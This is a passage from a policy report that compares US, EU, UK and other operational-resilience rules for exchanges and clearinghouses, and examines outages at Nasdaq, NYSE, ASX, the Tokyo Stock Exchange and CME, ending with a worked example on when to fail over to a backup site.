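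Besides spare capacity, the standard requires venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second, and to be able to cancel a member's orders and cut off its access. Members must test their own software against the venue's systems before they connect, and again before major updates. These duties address the risk that members' software causes a venue to fail even when the venue's own software is sound.

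The EU standard is also stricter than Regulation SCI on recovery and public disclosure. Venues must be able to resume trading within or close to two hours of a disruptive incident, whether or not it affects a whole region. They must tell the public immediately about severe trading interruptions, while the SEC requires notice only to itself and to a venue's members.

### Incident deadlines and supplier oversight in the EU

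Since January 2025 a broader law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to twenty kinds of financial firm in the EU, including banks, insurers, exchanges and clearinghouses. It also covers many brokers and dealers of the kinds that US regulators decided to leave out.

Firms must report "major" technology incidents, which detailed standards under DORA define largely by numbers. An incident is generally major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two of several thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime in a critical service, costs and losses above €100,000, and effects on more than 10 percent of the clients who use the service. A successful intrusion into critical systems can qualify without crossing these thresholds. The first report is due within four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after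 the firm becomes aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

If the auction fault of 14 April had happened at an EU exchange that classified it as major at noon, the first report would have been due by 4 p.m. The SEC would have heard sooner, because its rule requires immediate notice. But the EU's 24-hour limit normally starts when the firm becomes aware of the incident, not when a senior manager reaches a conclusion about it, so delays in internal escalation count against the limit. If a firm recognises only later that an incident is major, it has four hours from then to report it.

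Unlike Regulation SCI, DORA's standards on software changes require firms to plan in advance how to abandon a change or recover from one that fails. They also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out.

Foreign rules differ most from US practice in how they treat suppliers. The EU's banking, insurance and securities markets agencies can designate a technology company as critical to the financial sector, and one of the three then oversees it directly. The criteria include how much harm the company's failure would cause and how hard it would be for clients to switch, either because they have no real alternative or because their data and workloads would be difficult to move. The agencies made their first 19 designations in November 2025, using the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. The list included the cloud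 businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business was AI models. The criteria would not exclude such a company if enough banks came to depend on it.

An overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or admit inspectors, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the penalty could reach €1 million a day.

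Those penalties do not enforce the recommendations themselves. A supplier may decline to follow a recommendation and explain why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. The agencies designated the supplier partly because its clients would struggle to leave, so such an order would be hard to carry out. In practice, the overseer probably gains more from access to information that a single exchange could not obtain by contract.

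### Tolerable disruption in the UK

The UK kept the EU's trading venue standard when it left the EU, and has since added a regime that starts from services instead of systems. Since March 2022, banks, insurers, exchanges and clearinghouses have had to identify their "important business services" and set an impact tolerance for each. An impact tolerance is the most disruption a service could suffer before the harm to clients or markets became intolerable, and firms must express it at least partly as a length of time. By March 2025, firms had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

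An exchange might decide, for example, that its closing auction can be no more than 45 minutes late, because investment funds use closing prices to value their holdings. It would then have to trace everything the auction needs, including staff, data and outside suppliers, and test whether it could deliver a closing price in time if one of them failed. The exchange could meet the limit by restoring its main system or by using a simpler substitute. A recovery time objective for each computer would not encourage it to look for a substitute.

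Firms choose their own tolerances, which regulators can challenge. This suits services that differ widely, but it also lets a firm pick a tolerance it already knows it can meet. Still, once a firm has chosen, inspectors can compare its test results and real outages with a numerical limit.

The UK has a regime for suppliers to financial firms, called "critical third parties", whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Bank of England and the conduct and prudential regulators can then set rules for the supplier's services to financial firms, require tests and incident reports, give it binding directions, and restrict it from serving those firms. These powers are more direct than those of the EU's overseers, but they apply only to designated suppliers, and a year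 after the rules took effect the Treasury had not designated any.

### Where the regimes set numbers

In the table, an asterisk marks a duty with a numerical minimum or time limit that an inspector can check. The other entries mostly require reasonable policies or adequate effort, which the regulator has to judge case by case. Even a marked number may apply only to the plan, as with the SEC's two-hour recovery time, which is a goal. Most of the numbers are recovery times, and only the EU standard and its UK copy set a number for capacity. No regime specifies how long engineers must test a software change or how few users should receive it first. A regulator of AI developers that change their systems often could therefore copy procedures from these rules, but not a tested threshold for either.

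| Regime | Capacity | Software changes | Notice of failures | Backup and recovery | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | Estimates and periodic stress tests | Tests before release; quarterly reports to the SEC* | Immediate, then in writing within 24 hours*; quarterly if trivial* | After a wide-scale disruption: two hours for critical systems, next business day for trading* | Institution remains responsible |
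| CFTC rules for exchanges | Adequate capacity; regular tests | Regression tests, approvals and timely advance notice | Prompt | Generally next business day* | Exchange must manage its vendors |
| CFTC rules for clearinghouses | Adequate capacity; regular tests | Regression tests, approvals and timely advance notice | Prompt, if material | Next business day, or two hours if systemically important* | Clearinghouse keeps complete responsibility |
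| Principle 17 | Enough for rising and stressed volumes | Change management policies | No fixed deadline | Two hours, and settlement by the end of the day* | Operator manages the risk from suppliers |
| EU venue standard and DORA | Twice the five-year peak* | Tests, independent approval and a fallback plan | Within four hours of classification as major* | Trading resumes within or close to two hours* | Direct oversight of designated suppliers |
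| UK rules | Twice the five-year peak, copied from the EU* | Tests before release | Immediate for severe trading interruptions | EU venue standard*, plus time limits that firms set for themselves* | Direct powers over designated suppliers |

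## Outages caused by heavy load and software changes

Exchanges can fail when more messages arrive than their software can process, or when new code does something its developers did not intend. Regulators require capacity stress tests and change management to prevent these failures. Investigators of several outages in the United States and Australia have published enough detail to show which duties applied and whether the operator breached them or had an outage despite complying.

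### Loads that the tests had not covered

On 18 May 2012, Nasdaq opened trading in Facebook's shares with an auction. Its software took one or two milliseconds to find the price at which the most shares would trade, then checked that the orders it had used still matched those in the main trading system. If an investor had cancelled an order in the meantime, the check failed and the software calculated again. According to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News, each new calculation included only the first cancellation received during the previous one, plus any new orders that had arrived before that cancellation. A few rounds were usually enough. But at two milliseconds a round, the software could process at most 500 cancellations a second, and the auction could not finish while they kept arriving faster than that.

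Nasdaq had tested the auction with 40,000 orders but received more than 496,000 on the day. The auction should have finished at 11:05 a.m. but took until 11:30, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 4626*. During the delay, senior managers held an emergency call. They removed a few lines of code, expecting this to fix the problem, and went ahead without knowing the root cause, according to the SEC (2013). By then the software had spent 25 minutes recalculating but had worked through only about six minutes of orders, so it was 19 minutes behind. The auction left out more than 38,000 orders placed after 11:11. Some 30,000 of these stayed stuck for over two hours, when Nasdaq should have executed or cancelled them promptly. Officials had noticed just before the auction that its totals did not match their internal figures, but they did not address the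 discrepancy in the hours that followed.

No binding rule on stress tests applied to Nasdaq at the time. Under its voluntary policy of 1989, the SEC asked exchanges to test their systems under "a variety of simulated conditions" and send it the results, but it did not specify how heavy the simulated load should be. In 1991 the agency suggested that exchanges start working on capacity standards, but more than twenty years later it still had none to enforce. The SEC's charges over the Facebook launch instead concerned Nasdaq's own rules, such as the one that ranks orders by price and time. Nasdaq settled for $10 million, then the largest penalty against an exchange. It had made slightly more than that, about $10.8 million, from a short position in an unauthorised account, where it sold more than three million Facebook shares it did not own and later bought them back for less. According to the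 SEC, Nasdaq also proposed to pay its members up to $62 million in compensation, although its rules normally limited such payments to $500,000 a month or the amount its insurance paid, whichever was larger.

Nasdaq's data feed failed on 22 August 2013 after a malfunction at a rival exchange, NYSE Arca. According to a Nasdaq statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq Apologizes for Trading Disruption, Cites NYSE as Catalyst*, Arca connected and disconnected more than 20 times, using up processing capacity each time. Arca also sent quotes with wrong share symbols, which the feed had to reject. Nasdaq had tested the feed at 10,000 messages a second on each port, or connection, and The Register (2013) put its total capacity at about 500,000 a second across 50 ports. The extra work reduced capacity below the tested level just as Arca's attempts to reconnect produced bursts of more than 26,000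 messages a second per port.

Arca's traffic peaked at under 1,000 messages a second per port on a typical August day, so Nasdaq had tested for at least ten times the usual peak. This was the kind of capacity test that the voluntary policy called for, but the feed still failed. Nasdaq might well have met even the EU's later standard of twice the five-year peak without preventing the failure. It apparently had not tested what happened when a sender malfunctioned. This is Nasdaq's own account, and Arca's parent company declined to comment on it.

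Nasdaq halted trading in thousands of stocks from shortly after noon until half an hour before the close, after a software flaw blocked the switch to the backup, as IR Magazine's *Nasdaq trading outage caused unprecedented events* reported. The feed was working again within 30 minutes, and Nasdaq spent the rest of the halt on tests and consultation. The feed's computers would therefore have met a two-hour recovery objective, although investors could not trade for about three hours.

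A system can also overload itself. At about 10:05 a.m. on 31 March 2015, one of Arca's trading units got stuck in a loop while processing a single order. It sent 212 million unnecessary messages to the software that publishes Arca's market data, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC, NYSE American LLC* (2018). Even a generous forecast of customers' orders would not have included this load. Staff spent 20 minutes trying to clear the queue, then decided to suspend trading on Arca in the 134 affected securities. But they ran the wrong procedure from their manual and stopped trading in those securities on every US exchange. The wider halt lasted about 20 minutes, and Arca needed about two more hours to resume its own trading. The SEC found that Arca had broken the rules on market-wide halts, which do not allow a halt for a technical problem.

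### Changes that had passed their checks

Knight Capital lost $440 million in August 2012 in the most expensive failure of change management among these cases, but Knight was a broker, outside the scope of Regulation SCI.

The New York Stock Exchange and a sister exchange, now called NYSE American, stopped trading for about three and a half hours on 8 July 2015. A commentary published by IHS Markit repeats the explanation that the exchange had changed its software to prepare for market data with timestamps in millionths of a second. The commentary argues that the change was pointless because an order takes about 200 millionths of a second to travel between two of the data centres involved. If so, the exchange took a risk for almost no benefit. Duties to test software do not require anyone to consider whether a change is worth making.

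The SEC's order gives a timeline of the failure. At 10:45 a.m., monitoring systems began to report lost connections between the exchanges' trading units, each of which handles certain shares, and the gateways customers use to reach them. Other trading venues began bypassing the two exchanges at 10:51. By 11:07, senior operations staff believed the problem was persistent, and by 11:14 it had affected 22 of the 25 main trading units. Managers held a conference call at 11:17. The exchanges' president ordered a full suspension ten minutes later, and it took effect at 11:32.

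For much of those 47 minutes, many customers could not consistently reach the quotes for most of the shares traded there. The exchanges still labelled the quotes "automated", a label that generally bars other venues from trading at worse prices. The SEC treated the labels as negligent misstatements. It found that the exchanges had no reasonable standards for deciding when quotes no longer qualified as automated. The exchanges adopted such standards afterwards.

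In its order, the SEC did not fault the exchanges for how they tested or released the new software. The exchanges did not have to comply with Regulation SCI until 3 November 2015, almost four months after the halt, so the SEC had no specific rule on software changes to enforce. The SEC also did not explain why the connections failed. A change that left the trading units and gateways incompatible would fit the pattern, but the SEC's findings do not confirm or rule this out.

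A software upgrade led the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) to close its share market in November 2020. ASX installed a new version of its trading platform over the weekend of 14 and 15 November. Soon after trading opened on Monday, brokers noticed that some large companies had no opening trades, that buying and selling prices overlapped, and that confirmations were missing. The market regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC 2021), traced the errors to a defect in a function that combines orders in several securities so that either all of them execute or none do. About half of all trades in exchange-traded options used this function, but the defect also corrupted the data for ordinary shares, even though only a tiny fraction of equity trades used it.

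ASX had no automatic check for impossible data such as overlapping prices, so it learned of the errors from brokers and from its rival, Chi-X. It closed the market at 10:24 a.m. and announced at 2:58 p.m. that it would not reopen that day. Investors traded A$567 million of shares, compared with a daily average of A$10 billion the previous week.

The rival exchange Chi-X stayed open throughout but was a poor substitute. After ASX closed, only A$14 million of shares changed hands on Chi-X and in privately reported trades combined. The gap between buying and selling prices on Chi-X was about 20 times its usual size, partly because the firms that normally supply most of the orders had withdrawn them. Most brokers' software needed an open ASX market to work, and many brokers could not reconfigure it before the next day. About 356,000 unfilled orders were also locked inside ASX's system.

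According to iTnews' *Premature system go-live led to November full day ASX trading outage*, ASX said at the time that the parties to the project had tested this upgrade for over a year and held four dress rehearsals. IBM Australia, which ASX appointed as an independent reviewer at the regulators' insistence, examined 75 aspects of the project and judged that 58 met or exceeded leading industry practice. According to ASIC's *Update on the independent expert review of November’s ASX Trade outage* (2021), ASX had consistently followed its own process for change requests, and several parties had verified that the platform was ready and had not objected to the launch.

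IBM nevertheless found seven reasons to think the platform was not ready, including the number of known defects still open, gaps in end-to-end tests, the software's past quality and a lack of evidence that anyone had challenged the decision to go live. ASX's stated policy was to tolerate almost no disruption, and IBM thought nobody could reasonably have expected the test plan to achieve that. ASIC noted that ASX had not replayed records of past trading through the new software or asked brokers to simulate their normal activity, either of which might have revealed the sequence of events that triggered the defect. A regression test would have caught the fault only if engineers had already thought of that sequence. Hong Kong's derivatives market had to close after a similar fault involving combined orders, and its operator tested the fix in a practice session with market participants.

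IBM criticised ASX for waiting a long time to upgrade the platform, a delay that had added to the danger. Fewer releases are therefore not automatically safer, because an operator that postpones an upgrade has to keep running ageing software.

ASX ended the data errors by switching off the combined orders, which it restored in limited form five weeks later. Other faults took longer to contain. A feed of Chi-X's prices had stopped updating, so trades in Centre Point, ASX's venue for hidden orders, used wrong reference prices for two days. A function for cancelling orders in bulk then began to fail, and ASX suspended Centre Point orders from 18 to 23 November. ASIC estimated that the suspension cost investors about A$2 million in better prices. ASX could not switch off one type of Centre Point order separately, so staff had to watch for those orders and cancel them, and one traded before they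 could stop it.

Australian law required ASX to run a fair, orderly and transparent market with adequate technology and staff. ASIC had proposed detailed rules on change management but had not yet made them, so ASX had no detailed legal standard for its testing. ASX had mostly followed its own procedures but had tested badly. ASIC closed its investigation in November 2021 by adding conditions to the licences of ASX companies, and The Market Online reported that ASIC did not find a breach.

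### A ten-year-old error and a departing firm

The Australian settlement failure of 20 December 2024 stemmed from an outdated memory formula, not from a surge in trading or a new release. CHESS, ASX's settlement system, normally nets and settles each day's share trades in one batch at about 11:30 a.m. Before the batch runs, CHESS reserves memory for the firms involved, using a formula that counts authorised users and adds a margin. In 2014 ASX launched a product that let investors buy unlisted funds through CHESS, and each fund with trades to settle needed its own memory record. ASX's *CHESS Batch Settlement Incident Review* (2025) acknowledges that nobody updated the formula to count these records.

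For ten years, the mistake caused no failure because the last page had spare room. Suppose a page holds 100 records and the formula gives 401. CHESS then reserves five pages, enough for 500 records, and a day that needs 420 runs normally. If one firm leaves, the formula gives 400, CHESS reserves only four pages, and a day that needs 419 fails. ASX has not published the real figures, but it explains the failure this way, and a firm had left the system the week before.

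CHESS had previously handled significantly more users than it had on 20 December. It would probably have passed a stress test with extra users, because the formula would have reserved another page. The routine removal of one user exposed the fault, and an operator might not classify that removal as a software change.

ASX's monitoring raised an alert at 11:32 a.m., and the company told the public at 12:05 and regulators shortly after 12:15. The interbank payment system normally closes to such batches at 4:30 p.m. ASX obtained extensions until 6 p.m., but its engineers did not find a possible workaround until 6:31. They identified the fault on Sunday morning and installed a repair that afternoon. The delayed trades settled on Monday with that day's batch. ASX reported that no data had been corrupted.

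The failure violated a binding standard. The Reserve Bank of Australia requires ASX to plan for the two objectives in Principle 17, restarting within two hours and completing settlement the same day, and ASX met neither. According to the bank's *Out-of-cycle assessment of ASX Clear Pty Ltd and ASX Settlement Pty Ltd* (2025), ASX had contingency arrangements for only one stage of the settlement process. Moving the whole batch to Monday was technically possible, but ASX had never tested this with the firms that depended on it. The bank cut ASX's rating for operational risk to "not observed", the first time it had changed such a rating outside its annual review.

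The repair was also slow because ASX had only one core engineering team on the problem, so work on the cause stopped for four hours on Saturday morning while the team rested. ASX asked for outside help 28 hours after the failure began, and the specialist who helped find the fault was not available until hour 41. Even with testing before release, an operator needs enough people who understand the running system.

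ASX counted 20 updates on its website on the Friday and described regular briefings for regulators, but the Reserve Bank of Australia judged that its communication was neither proactive nor timely. According to the Reserve Bank's *Assessment of ASX Clearing and Settlement Facilities* (2025), a review after the incident found that the messages were vague and gave some firms the impression that ASX would probably fix the problem that day. The delay left some of those firms short of cash. ASX also kept security deposits that it would normally have returned at midday, and later credited the affected firms with A$1 million in total.

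Four months later, CHESS nearly failed in much the same way. Heavy trading on 7 April 2025, after US tariff announcements, and a change in one firm's systems together brought a batch close to a memory limit on the number of shareholder accounts. ASX had known about the limit since late January, but it did not consider a fix until the danger was immediate, and it told the central bank only the day before settlement might have failed.

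### Recurring causes

Of these failures, only the Facebook launch might have been avoided simply by testing with more orders. The tests before the other failures apparently did not include a malfunctioning exchange that kept reconnecting, an unusual sequence of combined orders, or a user count just below a threshold. Replaying past trading would help test unusual order sequences, but it can reproduce only what has already happened. Facebook's launch was larger than anything Nasdaq had prepared for, and a replay of any earlier settlement day in CHESS would have succeeded. Engineers therefore also need to feed systems deliberately faulty input and test values on either side of the limits written into the code.

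Operators also changed one component without adjusting another that depended on it. In the clearest example, ASX added a new kind of record to CHESS in 2014 but didn't update the formula for calculating memory. The loss of Chi-X's prices in 2020 involved the systems of two companies, and neither company could fully test them alone. Checking only the altered code would miss faults like these. ASIC now expects exchanges to test major upgrades end to end with brokers and other exchanges.

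In several cases, people had warnings and carried on. Nasdaq's officials saw that the Facebook totals did not match, New York's monitoring raised alerts for 47 minutes, and ASX knew about the April 2025 memory limit for more than two months. But stopping a market also does harm. In 2020, ASX halted its market within 24 minutes of opening, and most trading in Australian shares ceased for the day.

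Exchange operators often had milder options than closing everything. New York's exchanges could have relabelled their quotes or suspended only the affected shares, but they had not decided in advance what would justify either step, so managers had to decide during the failure. ASIC has since asked exchanges to set thresholds, regular decision points and a final time after which a closed market will stay closed for the day. Most brokers wanted that time to be two hours after an outage began, and no later than 2 p.m., so they would know when to move their orders elsewhere. Staff also need to rehearse partial shutdowns, since Arca's partial shutdown ended up halting trading across the country.

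### What case reports leave out

When a test catches a fault before release, there is no outage and usually no public report. The outages described here can therefore show that a control is not sufficient, as ASX's failure after a year of tests did, but they cannot show how many failures that control prevents. They also cannot establish that a missing control caused a failure. If nine in ten upgrades went live without a replay of past trading, most failed upgrades would lack one too, even if replays made no difference.

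Reviewers who know that a launch failed will also look harder for signs of trouble. Many successful upgrades may have open defects and gaps in their tests too, which are among IBM's seven warning signs. To find out whether the signs predict failure, reviewers would have to apply the same list to upgrades that went well, ideally without knowing the outcome. Operators' internal records of how many faults each kind of test caught before release, and how many it missed, would be better evidence. Inspectors can ask for these records, but outsiders seldom see them. The public knows about the near miss of April 2025 because Australia's central bank publishes its assessments of ASX.

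## Outages in which the backup failed or was not used

The Tokyo and New York exchanges, CME and Nasdaq all had backup equipment when their services failed between 2020 and 2026.

### Tokyo: a setting that blocked the switch

The Tokyo Stock Exchange trades shares on a system called arrowhead, which Fujitsu built and maintains. Its servers share files on a pair of storage devices. The exchange had specified that if one failed, the other must take over within 30 seconds. At 7:04 a.m. on 1 October 2020, a memory card in the first device broke. The second did not take over until 9:26, and the exchange closed its main market for the whole day.

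In Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020), a committee of outside directors traced the cause. Each device regularly sent the other a "heartbeat" signal. If one device's signal stopped, the other was supposed to take over 15 seconds later. A failing device could also send a "panic" message, which allowed the other to take over immediately, but the exchange had turned immediate takeover off. According to Fujitsu's manual, the 15-second takeover would still work, and on an older model it did. But the manufacturer had since changed the product so that, with immediate takeover off, a panic message blocked both kinds of takeover. The manufacturer had not recorded this change in the specification that Fujitsu used for its manual. Fujitsu's product manager had tested only the default setting on real equipment, not the setting the exchange used.

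Before the launch in 2019, Fujitsu and the exchange tested the takeover by cutting off the heartbeat, and the second device took over. On 1 October the failing device sent a panic message before its heartbeat stopped, a sequence they had not tested. The previous version of arrowhead had used the same setting for four years without trouble, but that was little evidence of how the setting would handle this kind of fault.

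Staff had no prepared commands for forcing a switch by hand, and five attempts between 8:16 and 9:23 failed. They also could not halt trading from either of two control screens or with an emergency command meant for when the screens were down, because all three methods needed files on the broken storage. At 8:54 they cut the network link to brokers instead. The matching software kept running, and at 9:00 it began executing orders that the exchange had been accepting since 8:00. The exchange sent out data on these trades for about a minute before staff cut the data link too, and at 9:11 it declared the trades invalid.

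Once the storage worked again, the exchange could reopen by reconnecting the brokers immediately or by rebooting first. If it reconnected them immediately, they would receive confirmations of the invalid trades. A reboot would delete those trades, but the brokers' own systems would still list their customers' orders as sent, and many could not resend an order until the exchange had notified them that the original had expired. The exchange asked brokers whether they could cope with a reboot. Those that could cope accounted for only about 38 percent of trading by value, compared with the 50 percent in the exchange's contingency plan, and all of them were overseas firms. Nobody had tried this kind of restart, even in the test environment. At 11:45 the exchange announced that it would stay closed.

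The committee considered that decision reasonable, given the poor preparation. It thought the outage would probably have done less harm if the exchange had refused orders from 8:00. But after an outage in 2012, brokers had asked the exchange to keep accepting orders during halts, and it had made this its normal practice.

Japan's Financial Services Agency inspected the exchange and issued orders to it and its parent company on 30 November 2020. According to the Financial Services Agency's *FSA Weekly Review No.419* (2020), the main problems were the faulty switchover setting and insufficient rules for resuming trading. The parent company published the orders in English in Japan Exchange Group's *Business Improvement Orders on System Failure and Clarification of Locus of Responsibility* (2020). The exchange had to:

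- build a way of halting trading that did not need the failed storage device
- find out which other important functions a single device could disable
- agree rules with brokers for refusing orders and reopening, and rehearse them
- establish who was responsible, and report regularly on its progress.

The orders did not include a fine, but the exchange's president resigned the same day, and the parent company's chief executive took a 50 percent pay cut for four months. The agency also criticised the exchange for putting more effort into preventing failures than into recovering from them, under the slogan "Never Stop". The exchange had by then set up a council of brokers, investors and software suppliers to work out how to handle trading orders already received and how to rehearse a reboot with brokers (Tokyo Stock Exchange, *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures*, 2020).

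### New York: a backup left running

On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange opened trading in most of its listed securities without the usual auctions. Fox Business' *NYSE stock trading glitch was 'manual' error* (2023) reported that the exchange blamed a "manual error" in its disaster recovery configuration. Two days later The Washington Times (2023) wrote that someone had left backup systems running at a data centre in Chicago. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) confirms that the backup was still on and explains how it disrupted the auctions.

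Staff had started the backup the previous evening for planned hardware maintenance. They later tried to shut it down but entered the commands on the main system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. At about 11 p.m., an automatic check of the backup failed, partly for that reason. Staff thought unfinished maintenance was the only cause and marked the check as resolved without asking a supervisor.

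The main system started shortly after midnight, so both it and the backup were running. At 1:01 a.m. the industry's shared data feed began accepting connections. For 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 listed securities, the backup connected first and sent a leftover quote with a price of zero. The feed published these quotes, and an exchange system that reads the feed marked the securities as already quoted that day. Normally the exchange publishes no quote for a security until its opening auction, so the trading software treated the marked securities as if their auctions were over.

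Alerts about mismatched data led staff to the backup, and at 1:48 they shut it down and restarted the main system. The restart erased the false marks from the main system, but the main system then reloaded them from the system that read the feed. By 3:33 staff believed they had solved the problem.

At 9:30 the software cancelled the orders meant only for the auctions and matched the rest, in some cases at prices far from those elsewhere. One company's shares moved by more than 27 percent within milliseconds. Because the day's price limits depend on the first trade at the listing exchange, trading in 84 securities paused automatically across the whole market. Exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades, and the New York exchange paid its members over $5.77 million for their losses.

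The exchange monitored whether each security had opened, but not whether an auction had taken place. At 9:48 it told the market that all its systems were working. When an SEC official contacted the exchange two minutes later, the exchange attributed the pauses to a client's quotes. Staff discovered the missing auctions at 10:09. The chief operating officer declared a reportable event at 10:15, and the exchange notified the SEC at 10:19. That was 49 minutes after the auctions failed, but only four minutes after the declaration, the point from which Regulation SCI measures the delay.

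In March 2026 the exchange settled with the SEC for $9 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that the exchange had violated Regulation SCI by having no written procedure for checking that auctions had run, and that it had broken its own rule requiring the auctions. The SEC did not treat the mistaken shutdown as a separate violation. The exchange now confirms that each auction has run, requires a second person to approve any override of a failed check, and verifies at start-up that the backup is off. Its trading system also keeps its own record of completed auctions instead of inferring them from the feed.

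### CME: a backup left idle

CME's futures markets run from a data centre in Aurora, near Chicago. CME sold the site to CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents space there. CyrusOne acknowledged that in November 2025 staff and contractors failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and that the cooling system became overloaded (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). CME said the first repair attempts made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. The site never lost power, but temperatures inside rose above 38°C.

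CyrusOne first told clients, including CME, about the problems at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November, Thanksgiving Day, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). Bloomberg put the start of the trouble about 12 hours before the outage, but CME's email announcing the halt went out at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours after the first warning. Neither company has said publicly how serious the warning sounded or whether it reached the people who decide on failover.

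CME had a backup near New York. A person with direct knowledge told Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, that CME chose not to use the backup because its information pointed to a brief interruption. CME repeatedly assured clients that a fix would come in the "near term". It finally set the reopening of its futures and options markets for 7:30 a.m. on Friday, according to Chepkova (2025), in *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers 'Flying Blind'*. That was almost 11 hours after the halt. One of its trading platforms, CME Direct, stayed offline for most of Friday.

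Other markets rely on CME's prices, so the damage spread beyond its customers. Some brokers had to quote prices from internal data, Chepkova reported. At least one currency market maker withdrew its quotes, according to *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. CyrusOne had installed extra backup cooling by the time futures reopened normally on Sunday evening, Insurance Journal reported in *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

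Staying in Aurora was clearly the wrong choice in hindsight. Whether it was unreasonable on Thursday evening is harder to judge, because that depends on how likely a quick repair seemed and how well CME expected the backup to work.

### Nasdaq: two feeds from one building

Exchanges commonly send each piece of market data twice, over an "A" feed and a "B" feed, so customers who miss a message on one can get it from the other. On 15 October 2026, both of Nasdaq's feeds from its site in Carteret, New Jersey, developed gaps, affecting all three of its US share markets. Nasdaq issued an alert at 11:27 a.m. and advised customers to switch to its Chicago feed, which was still working, according to KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. Customers could also ask Nasdaq to resend missing data.

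Nasdaq announced at 2:25 p.m. that the feeds were back to normal, 鲍 reported in *纳斯达克：新泽西设施网络故障致数据馈送中断，当日已恢复正常* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The company said trading had not been affected, and an unnamed source told Reuters the fault was a routine network problem. Nasdaq did not explain at the time why the fault hit both feeds. The Chicago feed presumably spared many customers the full three hours of gaps, but only those whose systems could use it.

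Two copies of a service protect it only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two feeds is down 1 percent of the time. If their faults are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each feed's downtime comes from faults that hit both, they are down at once at least 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If those shared faults lie in the building's network or cooling, adding a third feed from another city would reduce that figure, while adding one from the same building would hardly change it.

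Physical distance does not prevent every failure from affecting both a system and its backup. New York's backup was in a separate data centre, but its false quotes reached the main system through the data feed. In Tokyo, the control screens and the emergency command seemed to be independent ways to stop trading, but both relied on the same storage, which failed. Regulation SCI's requirement for geographically diverse backups mostly protects against physical causes such as floods and power cuts. Japan's order to trace which functions depend on a single device covers more kinds of failure, but takes much more work because engineers must trace software and data as well as buildings.

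### Why failover is a hard decision

An exchange can lose orders when it switches to a backup site. Chicago and New York are roughly 1,150 kilometres apart, and a signal in optical fibre takes about 6 milliseconds to travel between them. If an exchange waited for a backup that far away to confirm each order, every order would take at least 12 milliseconds. Arrowhead responds in 0.2 milliseconds, so few fast markets would accept that delay. The exchange could instead process orders first and copy them to the backup a moment later. If it received 100,000 messages a second, about 600 would be on their way to the backup at any instant, and it could lose them if the main site failed.

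A trader whose order may have been lost in the switch to the backup does not know whether it was executed. The trader may buy twice by sending it again or miss the trade by waiting. If a cancellation is lost, the backup may execute an order that the trader believes is canceled. Exchanges can reconcile their records with their members' before reopening, but this takes time.

Staff must also make sure that the main system is off. Otherwise it and the backup may both send out data, as in New York, or even accept orders. Making sure is harder when the main site is overheating or partly broken than when it has lost all power.

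Some members cannot connect to the exchange's backup. Fast trading firms place their computers inside the Aurora data centre, and some may have no other connection to CME. These firms also supply many of the quotes that other investors trade against, so a backup market could open on time with few orders and poor prices. Access would have been more uneven in Tokyo, where an early reopening would have admitted some overseas brokers but excluded most Japanese retail investors.

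Finally, managers have to decide whether to switch to the backup before they know how long the fault will last. If the main site recovers ten minutes after they start the switch, the switch will have made the outage longer. They may also need to interrupt trading again to move back.

### Comparing the expected downtime

A hypothetical example shows how these risks combine. Suppose an exchange's main site fails at 9 p.m. Engineers estimate an 80 percent chance that the repair will take 30 minutes and a 20 percent chance that it will take 10 hours. Switching to the backup has a 90 percent chance of taking 90 minutes and a 10 percent chance of going badly and taking 6 hours. Staff cannot abandon the switch once it has started.

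If managers wait for the repair, however long it takes, the expected downtime is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4 hours. If they switch at once, it is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.95 hours. Switching at once is therefore better on average, even though the fault will probably be short. Waiting for the repair beats switching at once only if the chance of a quick repair is above about 85 percent.

But managers can also wait 30 minutes and switch to the backup if the site is still down. Under this plan, the outage lasts half an hour if the fault is short and 0.5 + 1.95 = 2.45 hours on average if it is long.

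| Plan | Downtime if the repair takes 30 minutes | Downtime if it takes 10 hours | Expected downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the repair | 0.5 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Switch at once | 1.95 hours on average | 1.95 hours on average | 1.95 hours |
| Wait 30 minutes, then switch | 0.5 hours | 2.45 hours on average | 0.89 hours |

The deadline cuts expected downtime to less than half that of either other plan. Expected downtime is still lowest with the deadline if the backup is much less reliable. With only a 50 percent chance of a smooth switch, switching at once would lead to an average of 3.75 hours of downtime, compared with 1.25 hours if the operator waited 30 minutes first.

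In practice, managers may find it hard to keep to a deadline. Suppose that at 9:30 the engineers say they need another half hour and are again 80 percent confident. If managers believe them, the same arithmetic favours waiting until 10:00. Six such estimates in a row would keep the market closed for three hours, even though each decision looked sensible at the time. CME's repeated promises of a near-term fix suggest that something like this may have happened there, although nobody has published a record of its discussions. Each missed estimate should reduce managers' confidence in the next. If they agree on a deadline before any outage, they don't have to decide under pressure how far to trust a new estimate.

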